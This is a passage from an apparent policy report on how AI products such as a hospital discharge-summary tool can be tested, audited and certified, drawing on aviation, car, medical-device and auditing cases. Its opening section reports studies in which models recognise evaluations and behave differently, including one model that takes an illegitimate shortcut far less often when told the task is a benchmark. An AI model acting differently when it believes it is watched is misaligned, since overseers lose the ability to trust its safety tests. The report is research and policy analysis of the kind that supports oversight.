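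Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether 37 smaller models that anyone can download could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the team separated the purpose of a prompt from its format, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models dropped to about chance, because they had mostly been recognising the format of benchmarks.

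Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18 per cent. It fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the answer, but it also fell, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models therefore did not simply behave better when told about a test. Nayan and colleagues also found that recognition, behaviour and internal signals were only weakly related, so no single awareness score is enough to judge how far to trust a safety test.

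Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark. Its predecessor's rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and its author calls the work very tentative.

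Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them (Willison, 2025). In 2026 Anthropic said that recognition in Claude Sonnet 5 had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, a published account of the model's testing, Anthropic reported internal signs that recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

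Most of these experiments concern harmful requests and shortcuts. They don't show whether a model copies a medicine list more carefully when the record looks invented. A laboratory testing the discharge tool would have to measure that directly.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The following table applies the main countermeasures to the discharge tool.

| Measure | Use for the discharge tool | Main cost |
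|---|---|---|
| Secret, rotating items | Keep the test records private and replace some of them each year | New answer keys, and scores that are harder to compare between years |
| Fresh variants | Change names, doses and page order before each test | Pharmacists must check that the altered records still make medical sense |
| Sampling from real use | Check randomly chosen summaries from live wards | Privacy safeguards, and staff time because there is no answer key |
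| Access to internals | Look for signals in the base model that separate test records from real ones | Scarce specialists, and access that the developer may refuse |
| Unannounced checks | Test a hospital's working copy without warning the maker | Disruption, and the hospital's cooperation |
| Penalties | Fine the maker or withdraw the certificate for false statements | Long investigations to prove who knew what |
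| Pre-registration | File the test plan and pass rule before testing | Less freedom to adapt the test, and staff to compare plans with reports |

Test questions are hard to keep secret when the base model runs on its developer's servers, since the first test sends every question there. The laboratory can forbid the developer by contract to keep the questions, or insist on running the model on its own computers. Rotating the test records also makes scores harder to compare between years, because a better tool may get a worse score if that year's records are harder. The laboratory can reuse some records every year to measure the difference in difficulty, but those records are the most likely to leak.

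Computer-generated test variants take little effort to produce once a program exists to make them, but they share a structure that a maker can optimise for. New real cases are better where there is a steady supply. Hospitals discharge patients every day, whereas the torque table for an aircraft engine may not change for years.

Access to a model's internals could reveal that it recognizes a test even when its answers don't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models in one study distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. Nayan and colleagues could still read such a signal almost perfectly after rewording prompts so that the models' own answers were worse than chance. However, they did most of their internal analysis on two small models. The laboratory can use such a signal to decide where to look, but it would still have to compare the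 tool's errors on records that produce the signal with its errors on records that don't.

Makers can't easily prepare for checks that are unannounced or that sample real use. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Checks can also be selective. IIHS accepts video and data from a maker's own passenger-side test and runs occasional audit tests, which lets it rate more cars than it has time to test itself.

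A large penalty deters less if the maker doesn't expect to be caught. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* covers about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 per car. If Volkswagen had put its chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected penalty would have been about $730 per car. Penalties are also unsuited to honest optimisation, since a carmaker that strengthened the driver's side first did what IIHS had encouraged.

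*Pre-registration* deals with selective reporting. Before a drug trial starts, researchers publicly record the main outcome they will measure and how many patients they plan to include. In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Erick Turner and colleagues showed why this is necessary by comparing 74 antidepressant trials in FDA files with the published literature. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Researchers left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive.

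Registration seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when registration had become standard. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Registration works only if somebody checks trials against their registered plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in leading journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

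The maker of the discharge tool would register the exact version, the number of records, the definition of a harmful omission and the permitted number of failures. It would also have to register every attempt, including those it abandons. The laboratory could still report an unexpected problem with allergies, but it could not replace the registered outcome with one on which the tool happened to do well.

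### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

A maker that fails a secret test has good reason to ask to see the questions, because the answer key may be wrong. For example, a medical record might show on page 3 that a patient stopped taking aspirin and on page 40 that a doctor restarted it. If the pharmacist who wrote the key missed page 40, a correct summary counts as a failure. If the test permits no failures, that one mistake would keep a good tool off the market.

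Public tests also have advantages. Volkswagen exploited a published test schedule, but that schedule also gave regulators a standard result to compare with the road measurements. IIHS announced in 2016 that it was considering passenger-side ratings, which gave makers time to respond. Telling makers which hazards matter usually makes products safer, even if some makers improve them only for the rating.

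How much say a tester should give makers before changing its criteria depends partly on the consequences of failing. Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, notes that IIHS can change its criteria more easily than the federal regulator, which must follow a lengthy process and let the industry comment. A poor IIHS rating can hurt sales, but it doesn't make a car illegal to sell. A platform whose results decide whether a hospital may use a product should follow something closer to the federal procedure.

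The laboratory could publish the hazards, the pass mark, the scoring rules and some retired records, and keep only the current records secret. Every secret record would have to be within the published operating conditions, so a tool certified for adults could not fail on a child's record. After a failure, the maker would see the records concerned and could appeal to pharmacists who had no part in the test. The laboratory would then retire those records. A maker could abuse this by failing repeatedly in order to collect secret records, so the laboratory should limit retests and charge for replacing the retired records.

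### Finding a gap between test and field

Suppose the regulator allows a missing medicine of any kind, harmful or not, in at most 2 per cent of drafts. The laboratory finds one in 10 of 1,000 drafts, or 1 per cent, and the tool passes. Pharmacists then apply the same rules to 1,000 randomly chosen drafts from live wards, before any doctor has corrected them, and find 25, or 2.5 per cent. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the difference is

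√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0059,

or 0.59 percentage points. The gap is 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the pharmacists had checked only 200 live drafts and found five errors, the rate would have been the same but the interval would have included zero. Volkswagen's gap was so large that two cars were enough to reveal it.

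Vishwarupe and colleagues call the test result minus the result in real use the *evaluation differential*, here −1.5 points. They prove that it cannot be recovered from an average over both settings. For example, combining the two samples gives 35 errors in 2,000 drafts, or 1.75 per cent, which meets the limit although the tool exceeds it on the wards.

To find the cause, the laboratory can run the 1,000 ward records, with patients' names removed, through its own test set-up. If the error rate stays near 2.5 per cent, the original test records were probably too easy, or the maker had optimised the tool for records like them. In either case, the laboratory needs better test records.

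If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the setting itself makes a difference. Suppose 7 records produce an error in both settings, 18 only on the ward and 3 only in the laboratory. Because a language model's output varies between runs, some records will produce an error in only one setting by chance. But if the setting had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur only about once in 670 such comparisons.

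The laboratory should first look for ordinary faults, such as a record connector that loses formatting only on the ward, and confirm that the laboratory and the ward use the same version of the tool. If it finds none, it can gradually make the test records look more like ward records and see when the errors return. This may show what the tool is reacting to, but to establish whether anyone intended it, the regulator would need the maker's code, instructions and internal messages.

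## Deciding who tests, who pays and who checks the testers

Few laboratories can demand a maker's code or internal messages, and many depend on makers for their income. Suppose a laboratory testing the discharge tool has counted nine errors, and a tenth would make the tool fail. One draft says "continue as before" next to a medicine, and a pharmacist has to decide whether that counts as a missing dose. The maker is paying for the test and has two more products to certify next year. An honest pharmacist can still lean towards the answer the maker wants. How strongly depends on who employs the pharmacist, who pays the laboratory and whether anyone repeats its tests.

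### Four ways to organise testing

A public laboratory doesn't lose a customer when a product fails its tests. The law can give it the power to demand documents, and it can publish results that a private client would rather keep confidential. But it has to compete with AI companies for specialists while paying government salaries, and a minister who wants the industry to grow can cut its budget.

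Private certifiers can hire staff as demand rises, specialise in one kind of product and work in several countries. A well-known certifier also risks its reputation if it passes something dangerous. However, the maker usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one.

Delegation lets the maker's own staff make official findings on the regulator's behalf. These staff know the product's weak points and see the design from the start. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the delegated work itself. The drawback is that the staff who make the findings still depend on the maker for their pay and promotions.

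Self-certification gets products to buyers fastest and lets the regulator concentrate on the ones that cause trouble. Recalls and lawsuits are supposed to make the maker pay for its mistakes. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that liability alone may deter too little, because victims may not be able to trace the harm to the maker and the maker may not have enough money to pay. Suppose a wrong dose does $200,000 of harm, but only one injured patient in 20 connects it with the discharge tool. The maker can then expect to pay $10,000 per injury, so it loses money on any safeguard that costs more than that for each injury prevented.

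Car defects are easier to trace, but recalls can still come late. General Motors sold cars for years with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. It began recalling them in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

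Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as a new version of a design it had first certified in 1967. Boeing had a unit of employees authorised to make findings for the FAA. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to this unit by November 2016.

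Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. This rating made it easier to justify letting a single sensor trigger the software. FAA rules would not allow that if the failure could be catastrophic. The engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The crews of both crashed aircraft faced several alarms at once.

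MCAS became more hazardous during development. At first it could tilt the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if two kinds of sensor indicated an extreme manoeuvre. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation and dropped one of the two conditions. An international panel of aviation authorities, led by Christopher Hart, found in 2019 that the certification documents had not been kept up to date with these changes. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

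FAA specialists who decided how much training pilots needed also lacked this information. They had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it operated only in rare, high-speed conditions. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived these specialists. A jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

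The official reviews disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The House committee said the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA had a conflict of interest, and cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents had felt undue pressure. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and it supported delegation. Both reviews could be right, because a company and a regulator can complete every required step without anyone seeing the whole hazard. Delegation can't explain everything, since a regulator that does all the approvals itself still depends on what the manufacturer tells it.

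An independent laboratory might not have done better if Boeing had asked it only to check the code, because MCAS did what its specification said and would have passed. Somebody needed to challenge the assumption about pilots. The equivalent assumption in the discharge tool's safety case is that doctors catch nine in ten wrong doses. The maker's staff should not be the only people who test that assumption.

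Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers of large aircraft must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA can't delegate findings on critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must also approve employees who join a manufacturer's delegated unit, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the scope for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

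### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

An outside certifier's staff don't depend on the maker for promotion, but they may see much less of the maker's work. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French firm that made breast implants. It audited PIP's quality system and reviewed the design documents. According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test implants or examine PIP's business records.

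PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid it before the visits. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants. PIP went into liquidation, a French court convicted its founder of fraud, and patients who could not recover money from the firm sued TÜV Rheinland.

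A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The EU Court ruled in 2017 that the rules of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, the Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in 2021.

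EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples or watch the maker test them. A firm that cheats every day could still go years without such a visit. Checking purchase records is cheaper, and for AI products the base model developer's invoices are a close equivalent. They would show if the discharge tool's maker used a better model for the laboratory's tests than for hospitals.

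### Paying auditors from a common pool in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the way auditors are paid affects their honesty comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting plants there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, and published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013.

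About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. At the others, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the existing system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut back.

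The experiment changed several things at once, including the size of the fee, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. It also depended on engineers being able to repeat a reading soon afterwards and get a comparable result. A laboratory can do the same when testing the discharge tool if it keeps the exact version and settings. An audit of how carefully a company investigates complaints would be much harder to repeat because its result is the auditor's judgement.

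The medical regulator could run a similar pool for discharge tools. Each maker would pay a standard fee, and the regulator would assign a competent laboratory at random. A public laboratory would then repeat a fifth of the tests. If a private laboratory skewed the results of ten products, the chance that none would be retested is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The regulator should publish how often the second result contradicts the first. However, this system needs enough competent laboratories to choose from, and a new field may have only two or three.

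### Too few certifiers in the EU

The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, partly because of PIP, and then ran short of people to apply them. Every notified body had to qualify again under stricter criteria, and many products needed a notified body for the first time, including most software that informs treatment decisions.

The new rules began to apply in May 2021, but makers could sell most devices under old certificates until May 2024. In January 2023 the European Commission reported that there were 36 qualified notified bodies. By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire between 2022 and that date. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of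 2027 for the highest-risk devices and to the end of 2028 for most others, provided the maker had applied for a new certificate in time.

The extension kept devices on the market, but companies that had paid early for a new certificate gained little from doing so. A shortage of certifiers helps their independence, because a certifier with a two-year waiting list has less reason to please any single customer. But it can also charge more, and small companies are least able to wait.

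The AI Act has followed a similar course. Its main duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to appoint authorities and assessors. It wanted the duties to start once the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The amendment of July 2026 made those the fixed start dates. This lets companies plan, but the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

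For many of the listed uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the lack of standards will probably cause more trouble than the lack of assessors, because providers may assess their own systems. For AI in medical devices, however, the Act as passed in 2024 gave the assessment to the notified bodies that already review the devices, which would add to the work of organisations with long queues.

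### The UK market and the health AI laboratories

The United Kingdom is trying to increase the supply of private assessors before requiring anyone to use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies that offer AI assurance, which broadly means evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimates that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, growth of about 30 per cent a year, if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap plans a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

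A "third party" can also be less independent than a buyer might assume. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include someone in another department of the same company. Their method uses interviews with everyone from managers to the people a system affects, a scoring grid for each stage of development and a standard report. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The results are encouraging, but the trial was small and the team that designed the method also ran it.

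Kim and colleagues contrast assurance, which they see as constructive and continuous, with audits, which usually look for failures after deployment. A constructive assessor may well find problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But an assessor who spends months helping the maker improve the discharge tool is then judging their own advice. American law addresses this problem in accounting by forbidding auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to those clients.

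In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, promoted a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. Its leaders and their co-authors, including two federal health officials, set out the idea in *JAMA* in late 2023. Hospitals with many patient records and experienced data scientists could test products for hospitals that have neither. In 2024 the coalition published a draft scheme for certifying the laboratories. The scheme drew on the international standard for testing laboratories and required certified laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest.

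Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies and hospital systems could end up judging their smaller competitors. Many of the hospitals that could run such a laboratory also develop AI, so a start-up might have to show its discharge tool to a hospital that was building its own. Disclosing the conflict would not remove it. Other critics argued that each hospital needs to test a product on its own patients even after central testing, as the experience with Epic's sepsis model suggests. This is a reason not to rely on central tests alone, but many small hospitals can't test AI without help. In 2025 the coalition began to work on guidance for hospitals with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals.

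### Auditing the developers of base models

All three product makers depend on what the base model's developer says about its own safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify such statements at the companies with the most capable, or "frontier", models. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would have access to confidential material and publish a summary.

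The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels grade how much the auditor has verified, whereas aviation's assurance levels grade how bad a failure would be. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and accept that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

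Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to a job at a developer. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, and would probably gain business from the proposal.

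They recommend that a non-profit body check the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the work of auditing firms and can fine or bar them, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2023, after two decades of inspections, the board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected. Its inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

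American developers have promised to hire auditors, but on weaker terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump and technology executives agreed in late September on voluntary standards, including independent audits. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that the White House added deadlines in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

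Each company will therefore hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Two weeks before the accord, a group of campaign organisations had asked the Senate for stronger measures. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

### Government testing in the United States

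The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests base models for dangers to national security. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that expanded earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff can see what the model can do. A private laboratory hired to test the discharge tool would be unlikely to get such a version.

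This access depends on the developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate, classified assessment in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. By its own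 terms, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order doesn't mention CAISI, although it tells the agencies to consult NIST. The government may have good reasons to give the NSA the lead, since the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a measurement institute does and can keep the tests secret. But outsiders can't judge secret tests, and in August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which only the participating companies would see.

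The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers may not feel free to refuse. Either way, the classified results would be of little use to a hospital, because a model that is harmless in the hands of hackers can still leave a blood thinner out of a patient's summary.

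### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to make testing of frontier models compulsory, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

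*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing. Two less developed Senate proposals also differ on this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an unpublished draft by Senate negotiators, and *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) covers principles from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee.

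| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release |
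| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | Government could block some models, and developers could challenge this in court |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and third parties, with independent audits | Enforcement undecided |

Government evaluators inside a company would see more than a visiting auditor would, and they would not depend on the company for their pay. But they might grow sympathetic to the people they work beside every day, and the government would have to recruit enough of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that CAISI's capacity would also limit a framework in which it had to evaluate models before release but could not block them, because developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

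An aide on the Commerce Committee told Roll Call that the choice of tester should depend on the hazard. Tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security experts, while a third party might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. This is a sensible way to divide the work on base models, but it leaves open who should pay the third parties.

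### Arrangements for the three products

The regulator's pool suits the discharge tool because an error can kill a patient, and patients can rarely trace the cause. The maker's staff would still run most of the early tests, since they know the product best. The assigned laboratory would repeat a sample of those tests and run its own test of the assumption about doctors, using doctors the maker had not chosen.

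No regulator is available to run a pool for the maintenance assistant. The insurers of repair firms could set one up, since they would have to pay for some of the damage after an accident and so have a reason to want accurate results. Car insurers fund IIHS for much the same reason. Insurers might neglect mistakes that cost them little, such as a torque error that causes long delays but no accident, so the repair firms should help choose the tests.

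Self-certification is easier to defend for the in-car assistant, provided it only explains warning lights and the carmaker can correct it quickly in every car. But self-certification works only if somebody can find out what went wrong, and after an engine fire a driver may not remember whether the assistant said "stop now" or "stop soon". The carmaker should therefore have to record each answer about a red warning light and give the record to the driver and the regulator on request.

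## Making a result count in another laboratory or country

The regulator's pool for discharge tools works only if a second laboratory can repeat the first one's test. If the second finds more errors, the first may have favoured the maker, or it may just have used easier records or interpreted "continue as before" more leniently. The same doubt arises when a maker asks another country's regulator to accept its results.

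### How laboratories make results comparable

Older fields of testing have a routine for making results comparable between laboratories. For example, two laboratories that measure lead in drinking water follow the same written method. Each states its uncertainty, so results of 9 ± 2 and 11 ± 2 micrograms per litre don't conflict. Both check their instruments on a reference sample of water whose lead content a metrology institute has already established.

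They also take part in *proficiency tests*, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results. The organiser sends out portions of one sample without revealing the answer, then gives each laboratory a score,

z = (x − X) / σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the agreed value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

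*General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (ISO/IEC 17025, 2017) sets requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation. It applies to all organisations that do laboratory work, whatever their size. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent and its equipment is calibrated. It must also confirm that it can carry out a standard method properly, or validate a method of its own. It has to evaluate the uncertainty of its results, keep records that would let someone repeat the test, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can.

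The standard for accrediting laboratories doesn't prescribe specific tests, so crash-test and water laboratories can both use it. An accreditation body assesses each laboratory for a listed scope of methods, so a laboratory accredited to test conventional software may have no accredited method for testing language models. Accreditation bodies also assess each other under an international arrangement signed in 2000, which helps a report from one country gain acceptance in another.

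A laboratory for AI products could meet most of these requirements now. Reference items are harder to provide, because they have to stay the same as they move between laboratories, and a model on its developer's servers may change. A shared platform could instead use a frozen copy of an open model, with fixed settings, to check a laboratory's whole procedure. It could also use a set of stored discharge summaries, whose errors a panel of pharmacists has agreed on, to check only the grading.

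### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have tried something close to proficiency testing on AI models through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* that members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published three joint exercises.

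| Exercise | Members known to have run models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | One open model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages, and one model's hacking skills |
| July 2025 | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK | AI agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information in nine languages, and their hacking skills |

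The exercises had no agreed correct value, so they couldn't show which laboratory was right. Members mainly wanted to learn how much the method matters.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, in the first exercise, three institutes gave Meta's Llama-3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems and got scores more than 5 percentage points apart. They shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to how their software extracted the final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

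Debugging could not remove the gap between the three countries' scores on the reading test. The UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with help, while the British score better reflects what it does when someone simply asks. A certificate for the discharge tool avoids this ambiguity if it specifies the exact instructions as part of the product.

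Small wording changes can also alter what a test measures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an English prompt that asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", and this more innocent wording affected the response. In another prompt, the translator had changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word. A laboratory that translated the discharge tool's test records could easily introduce similar errors and blame the tool for the results.

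Graders also disagreed. In six of the ten languages, the automated grader's verdicts differed from people's more than 5 per cent of the time, with the largest gap in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable, a failure rate of 20 per cent. The automated grader caught only 41 of those, which put the rate at 10 per cent. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. When a French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, only the French annotator thought the instructions were detailed enough to use.

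Automated graders and people disagreed more often in the third exercise, which tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one grader differed from people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23 to 41 per cent. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which people counted as a failure but some automated graders counted as a pass. Part of the increase in disagreement may come from better procedure. In the second exercise, the Japanese annotators could see the grader's verdict before giving their own, whereas the third exercise kept the verdicts on a separate sheet.

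### Repeated runs

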